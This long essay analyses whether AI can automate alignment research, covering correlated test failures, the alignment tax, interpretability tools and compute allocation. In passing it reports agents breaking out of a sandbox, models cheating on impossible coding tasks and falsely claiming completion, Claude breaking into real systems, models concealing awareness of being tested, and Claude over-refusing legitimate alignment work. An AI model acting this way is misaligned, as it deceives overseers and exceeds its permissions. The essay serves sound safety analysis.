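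One hard task is deciding how much a proxy (something measurable that stands in for alignment) reveals about a model. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. They measure other things, such as how often it lies in a test or whether a safety method works on a weaker model, and then have to judge what the results imply about how the powerful model will behave when the stakes are real. Another hard task is combining many results whose possible errors are connected.

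Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This mistake was tolerable for decades because it did little harm and later work corrected it. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake when the released model causes a catastrophe.

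This part of the argument is weaker for failures that appear early and do limited damage, because developers can respond to them by trial and error. For example, OpenAI improved its monitoring after its agents broke out of their sandbox in July 2026. The argument is much stronger for a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm, because its developer would have no earlier failures to learn from.

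Models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of attempts. The testers could easily catch these false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible. Reviewers have no known answer to check against when they read that a new training method has removed a model's tendency to deceive.

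### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make undetected errors too, so automation makes the problem worse only if reviewers miss more errors in AI's work than in human work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss in either.

Optimisation pressure is probably the most important reason that safety research is hard to check. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten coding mistakes but only one in ten wrong interpretations of a result. Training then penalises the agent mainly for its coding mistakes. Reviewers find fewer errors over time and may conclude that the research has become reliable, although its interpretations are as bad as before.

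Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent could reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might give a test away through details that a reviewer would never check.

Agents' work is also more alike than the work of separate human teams. Ten teams at different universities have different habits and will probably overlook different things, while ten copies of one model have the same training. If that training led one copy to skip a certain control experiment, the other nine would probably skip it too, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

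Connections between papers, such as a shared flaw, become harder to find as the number of papers grows. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while a thousand papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because some dependencies can involve three or more papers and not show up in any single pair. Reviewers would also have less time for each paper.

Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. An agent might base its prediction that a model will stay honest on a pattern across millions of training runs, which it can describe only with concepts that people don't have. Reviewers could check whether the agent's earlier predictions came true, but not whether its reasoning still applied to a new and more capable model.

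These problems become more serious as agents take over more of the research. In Anthropic's two studies, people chose the measures and the agents tried to improve them. If agents later design the measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect every result that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at that stage to a funding body's, judging the results of research they did not do.

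### Five tests with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer runs five tests for a dangerous fault, and each test misses the fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. But if all five share one flaw, they may miss exactly the same faults, and the chance that they all miss is then 20%. The developer sees five passes in either case.

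The table shows how much this matters when the chance of a fault before testing is 10%, assuming the tests never flag a sound model. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes all five tests miss the fault. Otherwise, the tests miss it independently, at a rate that keeps each test's overall miss rate at 20%.

| How the tests fail | Chance that all five miss the fault | Chance of a fault after five passes |
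|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% | About 1 in 28,000 |
| With a 5% chance of a shared blind spot | 5% | About 1 in 180 |
| Always together | 20% | About 1 in 46 |

A small chance of a shared blind spot therefore removes most of the benefit of having five tests. Adding 45 more tests with the same blind spot would barely help, since the chance that all 50 miss the fault would still be 5%. Each result may be accurate for what the test measures, but it is a mistake to multiply the miss rates as if the tests were independent.

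Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on one theory of what drives AI behaviour. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. Connections between results can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every earlier result that assumed it couldn't do so becomes doubtful at once.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report on LessWrong, points out that many of the later claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic treats the absence of severe misalignment in earlier models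 as evidence that newer ones don't have it either. This is good evidence only if the earlier models could not have hidden severe misalignment.

So if the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, several reassuring findings lose much of their value at once. Anthropic lists this first among the assessment's limitations. Assessors can allow for a connection like this, for instance by mapping which results depend on which assumptions, but only if they have noticed it.

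### How the tax can fall only on paper

An overconfident assessment can make the alignment tax appear to fall when it hasn't. Gan's formula for how quickly safety research produces knowledge shows how large the error could be. If a developer has to learn twice as fast as usual to keep the hazard level steady, its required safety share is 45%.

Suppose automated researchers appear to double the safety yield. The developer calculates that safety now needs only 5% of its compute instead of 45%, and moves the difference to customers or capability research. But half of the new safety results are wrong in ways nobody has noticed, so the true yield hasn't changed. The measured tax has fallen to 5%, while the true tax is still 45%.

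The developer is now learning half as fast as it needs to. With Gan's yield of 0.086 a month, and if the required speed stays the same, the hazard grows by about 9% a month while the developer believes it is steady. After a year it is 2.8 times as high. The company's accounts show the extra compute, but the increase in hazard isn't recorded anywhere.

An assessment can also be too pessimistic, leading a developer to pay for protection it doesn't need. The developer is more likely to discover this kind of error than an overly optimistic one, because it has much more reason to investigate a warning that is delaying its next model than a favorable result that saves it money.

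A lower alignment tax is therefore trustworthy only if the developer has also checked the research behind it. Those checks are part of the tax, and they could offset much of the reduction from automation if they depend on a small number of human experts.

### Judging the researcher as well as the research

*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more hopeful view. Carlsmith points out that people usually judge a piece of work partly by how it was produced. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little, since it could easily invent one.

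A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer has hidden on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has strong reasons to think the programmer is honest. Similarly, if developers could show that an automated researcher was trying to do good work, they would not have to catch every trick in its results.

This also weakens Leike's argument that people who can't judge AI's alignment proposals couldn't judge human ones either. People who accept a colleague's proposal usually have some evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right. They have much less such evidence about an AI model, and getting more is itself a problem for alignment research. Even a well-intentioned model could make the honest but systematic errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

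Like Leike, Carlsmith asks the first automated researchers only to match the best human experts, so people don't yet have to evaluate superhuman work. But human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer aiming for that level must first decide whose judgment to rely on.

Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that much alignment research is empirical. Some of it improves a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Some resembles ordinary biology or physics, where researchers interpret one experiment, predict the result of another and then run it. People have judged both kinds of work well, but their record is much worse in philosophy and long-range forecasting, where they must judge arguments mainly by thinking about them. He puts conceptual alignment research in this second group.

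Carlsmith wants to automate empirical work early and use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Anthropic's studies support the first part of this plan, at least for problems where results can be scored. But even in a mostly empirical research programme, someone eventually has to combine the results into a safety case, and he agrees that this step is partly conceptual.

He is cautiously optimistic that building the first human-level alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. In that case, people might be able to do most of the fuzzy work for that system themselves. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that people are bad at this work too, and that one overconfident assessment could cause a disaster. Both sides accept that some fuzzy work is unavoidable, but they disagree about how much can go wrong in it before better methods arrive.

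### Training on tasks that people can check

If people can't reliably grade an agent on the hardest judgements, they could train it on easier ones and hope that its skill generalises to the harder ones. Suppose people can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They could train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. If it does well, they have some evidence that training on the medium problems would prepare it for the hard ones.

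The methods from Anthropic's April study have carried over unevenly to new tasks and models. Anthropic found these limits because it could also score the new tasks. A similar failure might go unnoticed in a judgement that people can't grade, such as whether a set of experiments rules out scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Its developer hopes it will then be able to design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict their results.

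They also do not accept AI's success at writing as evidence that it will learn hard research judgements in the same way. Writing has no precise standard of quality, but people can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models on their feedback. Such training is harder for research judgements when people approve of the wrong answer.

Researchers could test generalisation on completed projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. They could give an agent the early notes and results, ask it to continue, and compare its conclusions with what the human team found. Carlsmith suggests similar experiments in fields such as string theory. These experiments would provide evidence about research judgement, but only on questions that people have already answered. A scheming model could also do well on all of them and be dishonest only on questions that nobody can check.

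### Review and debate with AI's help

Developers can also use AI to help people check the work, which is called scalable oversight. One method breaks a difficult question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the AI defending the correct answer can identify a specific mistake in its opponent's case, so that the judge has to check only that point.

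Researchers can test debate on questions whose answers they already know. One AI argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and the researchers see which side convinces a judge who doesn't know the subject. They can also plant subtle mistakes in research papers and measure whether reviewers find more of them with AI help. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far these methods can go. He doubts that a large team of people hired online for small tasks could evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI divided up the work and debated it for them.

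Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions helps only if people judge those questions better than the original one. Some of them are still fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next frontier model.

The answers also have to be combined. Debate suits an argument whose conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another. In the example of the five tests, a reviewer could judge every test correctly and still conclude that the chance of missing a fault was 0.03% when it was 20%. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method handles this problem satisfactorily. They suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings and that people could examine properly. A separate agent would test the new studies by trying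 to predict the original conclusions from them. They report no trial of this proposal.

AI agents can help search a large number of records and still miss some that matter. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The AI agents it used to find the relevant records missed a set of tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. The records contained a fourth break-in, from January.

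Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. People could never have read so many records, but they knew what to look for. Unauthorised access to a computer leaves fairly clear traces, whereas an error in reasoning about whether a model is scheming may not leave any.

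Outside experts can provide a more independent check if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers with this little access can find gaps in an argument, but they can't discover that the underlying experiments were faulty.

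METR later had much more access when it examined the dangers of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, the two organisations could not fully agree on what the evidence meant.

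### What interpretability can add

Looking inside a model could provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, but by December 2026 it was concentrating on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

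One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, the problem Pachocki raised. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity, to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to investigate its causes afterwards. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

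One of these tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two copies of the model under examination. One copy learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training gives both copies a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

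Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such evidence could help researchers interpret a perfect test score like Astra's. Agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods. This result is more encouraging than the earlier finding that such tools don't clearly help agents.

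But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could contain enough information to reconstruct the activity and still mislead the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods. The tool can give investigators a good lead, but a reassuring description doesn't prove that a model has no hidden aims.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Others remain more ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers at the company Goodfire can now understand most individual neurons (the small computing units inside a model), even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, investigators would have to work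 out from billions of understandable parts whether the whole model was scheming.

An imperfect internal check can be useful if it fails for different reasons than other tests do. Suppose five behavioural tests share a flaw and together miss 20% of faults. Adding five more tests with the same flaw would leave the miss rate at 20%, while adding an internal check that missed half of all faults for unrelated reasons would cut it to 10%. However, both parts of Anthropic's translation tool begin as copies of the model they examine, so investigators can't assume that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

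## Whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research

Running experiments is easier to automate than judging what their results mean. If safety research needs more of that judgement than capability research does, AI will speed up safety research less, and safety knowledge may grow too slowly for the alignment tax to fall. Even equal speed-ups may not be enough, because capability research also keeps getting more compute.

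AI has already made capability research faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety research, so any comparison must rely partly on how the two kinds of work differ.

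### Finding out what works

When capability researchers change how they train a model, they can soon tell whether the change helped. They score the new model, keep the change if the score rises, and try another. During pre-training they can also watch the loss, a single number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

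Alignment researchers have no direct measure of alignment and must rely on proxies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that their job grows as models improve, because more capable models can misbehave in more ways and researchers have to test for each one.

This difference affects how much a developer gains from having AI agents generate more ideas. Suppose the agents propose 100 ideas in each field, and ten in each field work. A capability test that passes 99% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones will accept about ten good ideas and one bad one. A safety test that passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones will accept eight good ideas and 18 bad ones. If the agents then produce ten times as many ideas, the safety test will accept 80 good ones and 180 bad ones, and people will have to separate them.

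An Anthropic test shows how well AI can do when the score is reliable. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean Claude can make real training runs 52 times as fast.

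Safety researchers could set up more of their problems so that solutions can be scored, as Anthropic did in its two studies of automated researchers. For example, if researchers scored each method of filtering harmful documents out of training data by how much misbehaviour it prevented per document removed, an agent could search for the best method. AI can then do useful work on these problems, provided the score measures what the researchers care about.

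Capability scores can mislead too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. But a company that overestimates a model's abilities will usually find out when customers complain or leave, whereas customers are much less likely to notice that a model is scheming.

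Companies would like AI to do biology, law and management, which, like alignment research, require judgement that is hard to grade. They have a strong commercial reason to train models that judge well, and safety researchers could use those models. This makes it less likely that alignment research will remain far harder to automate than every other science. Commercial training would help less with questions that have no commercial equivalent, such as whether a model is hiding its aims from the people testing it.

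### The work that people still do

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI can do a fraction a of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose AI does 95% of capability work and 80% of safety work, in both cases 20 times as fast as people. The speed-ups are

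capability research: 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 10.3

safety research: 1 / (0.20 + 0.80/20) ≈ 4.2

A capability project that used to take 100 weeks now takes just under ten, while a safety project that used to take 100 weeks now takes 24. People spend 20 of those 24 weeks on work they do themselves.

Faster AI widens the gap between capability and safety research. If the agents work 100 times as fast as people, capability research speeds up by a factor of 16.8 and safety research by only 4.8. Safety research can't become five times as fast while people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed. But if the agents stay at 20 times human speed and people get tools that double their own speed, safety research speeds up by a factor of 7.1. A developer in this position should therefore prioritize helping people judge results over getting faster agents.

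The percentages are invented, but there are reasons to think people do a larger part of safety research than of capability research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment work by how easily AI can take it over. Running a fully specified experiment is the easiest kind, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all of it within 6–12 months. Turning a vague worry into a precise question is much harder. For instance, a researcher who wants to test for deception has to define it well enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing.

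Africa expected AI to help with this harder work mainly by suggesting possibilities for people to assess, which might make them about twice as productive. He did not expect a bigger change within 18 months. He also thought most of his team's research was stuck on this work, since people in three of its five programmes said they had not yet found the right questions. He expected AI to take over the choice of research directions last.

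Capability researchers also have to choose directions, and AI is improving at this. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed different models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

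Claude can often help a researcher who has gone off course. But when the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic argues that this limitation may not matter much for AI progress, because ideas that transform the field come years apart. Most of the work in between is making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Safety researchers can also work this way, but only on failures they know about.

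Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models' judgement on tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in a second round in November, but none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

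On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These weaknesses would slow down capability research too, but researchers there can soon spot a bad idea because the benchmark score doesn't rise. A model that overrates its own work is a bigger problem for a developer that wants AI to review safety research.

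Safety researchers also have to deal with models that have learned to refuse suspicious requests. Researchers who study deception may need a model to write deceptive text or to train another model to lie. Africa mentions that, in the UK AI Security Institute's experience, Claude refuses too much alignment research. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, since a developer can give its own safety team a version of the model that refuses less.

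### Compute for experiments

The best argument that AI might help safety research more is that capability research needs so much compute. A company with a million AI researchers still has a limited number of chips. If testing each new idea takes a large training run, most of those researchers will be waiting for chips.

Some ideas do need large tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training improvements that do little for small models and much more for large ones. In its made-up example, a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but the gain rises to four times when the run is 100,000 times larger. An agent that tested this design only on the small run might well discard it.

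Many safety experiments are small by comparison. The agents in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues trained each model for about half an hour on one chip. More AI labour can help right away in research like this, because the agents don't have to wait for large amounts of compute.

The bottleneck example can take this into account. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 40% of the time in a capability project and 10% in a safety project, and AI can't shorten the wait. AI speeds up the rest of each project as before. The speed-ups become

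capability research: 1 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.0975) ≈ 2.2

safety research: 1 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24) ≈ 3.2

Safety research now speeds up more, even though people still do a larger share of it. With these figures, it gets the larger speedup whenever capability researchers spend more than about 24% of their time waiting. Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages, and they probably differ between projects.

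Recent capability progress has depended less on enormous training runs than this argument implies. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute these models took. If better ideas are the main source of progress, AI that finds them can greatly speed up capability research.

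But researchers also need compute to find those ideas, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may train its final model with modest compute after using much more on failed experiments. His account therefore weakens the claim that progress depends on ever larger final training runs, but doesn't show that AI labour can replace compute.

Davidson doubts that ideas which work only at large scale will slow capability research much. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, in which case their figures already reflect most of this problem. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

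Safety research could also lose some of its advantage as models improve. Researchers may have to study scheming in the most capable models, which take a lot of compute to run, because weaker models can't scheme well. Safeguards can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI's new monitors used roughly a fifth as much as the activity they monitored. So safety research needs the least compute for problems that show up in small models, and AI agents have already done best on those problems.

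### More code, and more progress

AI companies have published several figures for how much AI speeds up their work. Most measure output, such as the amount of code written, but the alignment tax depends on how much more capable or safer the models become.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

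AI can increase output without speeding up progress if people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent four years on it, so Claude did not save the company four years of work. For this reason, a survey by METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI sped up their tasks and how much it increased the value of their work.

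People also find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. According to METR (2026), AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, while more recent ones speed them up. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. METR says this probably makes the measured speed-up too low, since the developers who refused may be the ones AI helps most.

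Anthropic's staff surveys have also drawn criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too broad. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the later figure of a fourfold productivity gain and suggests asking employees who understand the different meanings of "speed-up". The author would expect very advanced AI much sooner if the figure were correct.

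Researchers can measure progress more directly by comparing the models themselves. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) does this with "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to match a new model using an older model's algorithms. If the new model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute rose fourfold. A safety equivalent would have to compare how likely each model was to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

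*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one kind of work in AI research, and better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments. The post's guess is that better algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from bigger training runs and more data. If the algorithms' share is 70%, an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.2 means they are improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

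METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a higher figure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

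The table compares these estimates. They don't all cover the same period, but the figures for output are much higher than those for progress.

| What the estimate measures | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Output, by researchers' own estimates | 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Speed of engineering work | 1.6-fold | *My picture of the present in AI* |
| Rise in Anthropic's capability scores | 1.9-fold (range 1.1–2.9) | METR |
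| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4-fold | METR |
| Overall AI progress | 1.15–1.2-fold | *My picture of the present in AI* |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by about 1.8. Anthropic had reached a similar figure, writing in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

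The faster progress may have other explanations. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic's scores may have jumped because the company was catching up with its rivals or had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Epoch's own benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, before the newest models came out.

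Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. The result also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest.

Despite these gaps, the evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up capability research considerably, at least at Anthropic. This effect is likely to continue for now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

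Half of the data needed for a comparison with safety research is still missing. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study suggests a large speed-up in output on one safety problem, but progress may have been close to zero, since the one method Anthropic tried on a commercial model made no measurable difference.

### Compute and staff for safety

Even if AI made both kinds of research equally productive, a developer could still use AI mostly for capabilities research. OpenAI, for example, promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

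Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of compute it covered would have shrunk over time, because the promise applied only to the compute the company had in 2023. If a company's compute grows eightfold, as it does during the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, a fifth of the original amount is only 2.5% of the new total.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. It put about 6% of its research compute into safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures. That would be useful because METR had intended to check the division between capabilities and safety during its autumn assessment, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion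 about it.

Safety's share of compute matters more as AI takes over the research. The size of a human safety team need not depend on how many chips it uses, but AI agents need chips to run as well as to do experiments. If 6% of the compute for running agents goes to safety, only about one agent-hour in 17 is spent on safety.

Capability research also attracts money more easily. A better model brings in customers, and the company can spend the revenue on more chips and researchers. Most safety results bring in no revenue directly, so managers have to fund them with money other teams earned, unless the safety work also improves the product.

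Finding people to do the work that AI can't may be even harder. Africa reports that Google DeepMind has struggled to fill positions in theoretical safety research. He recommends that funders stop paying for people who mainly run experiments and instead fund senior researchers with good judgement, because each of them can now direct much more work. Researchers usually take years to develop that kind of judgement, whereas a company with enough money can buy chips in months.

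Developers could shift resources to safety quickly if they chose to. A capability team also needs chips for experiments, which limits how much AI labour it can easily use. As AI labour becomes cheaper, a developer gives up less by assigning some of it to safety work that needs few experiments, such as reviewing code or looking for flaws in a safety argument. How much it assigns will still depend on how much its managers think it can spare.

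### Institutions and irreversible mistakes

Many plans for automated alignment assume that safety research is slow because researchers, human or AI, are not clever enough. On this assumption, the work will speed up as models improve and keep pace with the risks those models create. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this assumption is wrong. It agrees that AI could help with alignment but claims that institutions are the main obstacle to using it well. It argues that smarter models will not remove this obstacle by themselves, so developers and others need to build the capacity to use automated research before that research is available.

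Some of the evidence fits this argument. OpenAI's Superalignment team had leading researchers and a public promise of compute, but it could not get the chips it needed. At Anthropic, people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have more new ideas than the company has time to pursue. These problems concern budgets, authority and the organisation of work. If a company needs a year to hire reviewers, agree on standards for evidence and give outside experts access, and it starts when the critical period begins, the period may be over before it finishes.

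However, capability research faces institutional problems too. Anthropic's overloaded code reviewers slow down both kinds of work, and the company responded by having Claude review every proposed change. Anthropic checked past incidents on its public website and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Competition gives companies a stronger reason to fix whatever delays their next model than to fix what delays safety research. So the ICML argument explains a difference between the two kinds of research only if institutions improve faster where there is more money to be made.

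Better models might also help build the institutions. They could draft standards, check that teams follow them, and organise evidence for outside reviewers. But managers would still have to give those reviewers real authority, including the power to delay a release.

A different view is that safety research would be harder to automate even in a well-run institution, because companies can recover from mistakes in capability research. If a new training method fails, the company loses time and money and goes back to the old method. It can let agents make thousands of such mistakes as long as a few of their ideas work. But if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe, it may not get another attempt. On this view, capability research may be easier to automate, and no amount of effort by safety researchers could fully close the gap.

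This reasoning applies when a developer uses experiments on small models to decide whether to deploy a model that could do irreversible harm. It doesn't apply to most of the experiments themselves, since researchers can throw away a poor way to reduce sycophancy just as they would a poor training method.

Careful developers will probably want people to make that decision for as long as they can, even after AI becomes good at it. In the bottleneck example, some of the 20% of the work that people do would then stay at human speed by choice. A developer that let AI decide would avoid that delay and could release its models sooner than its more careful rivals.

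## How rival developers respond when safety gets cheaper

A developer that lowers its alignment tax has to decide what to do with the resources this frees. If it used to need 20% of its compute for safety research, and a new method gives the same protection for 10%, it can keep using 20% and build safer systems. Or it can move the spare 10% to capability research and build equally risky systems sooner. Its rivals have the same choice, and each has to guess what the others will do.

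The second response is risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, compares it to seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where extra risk-taking usually removes some but not all of the safety benefit. The effect could be worse in AI, because companies also take risks to beat their rivals.

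### A race in which only winning matters

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer starts with some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer by reducing its effective capability, and the developer with the most capability left wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between developers. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster.

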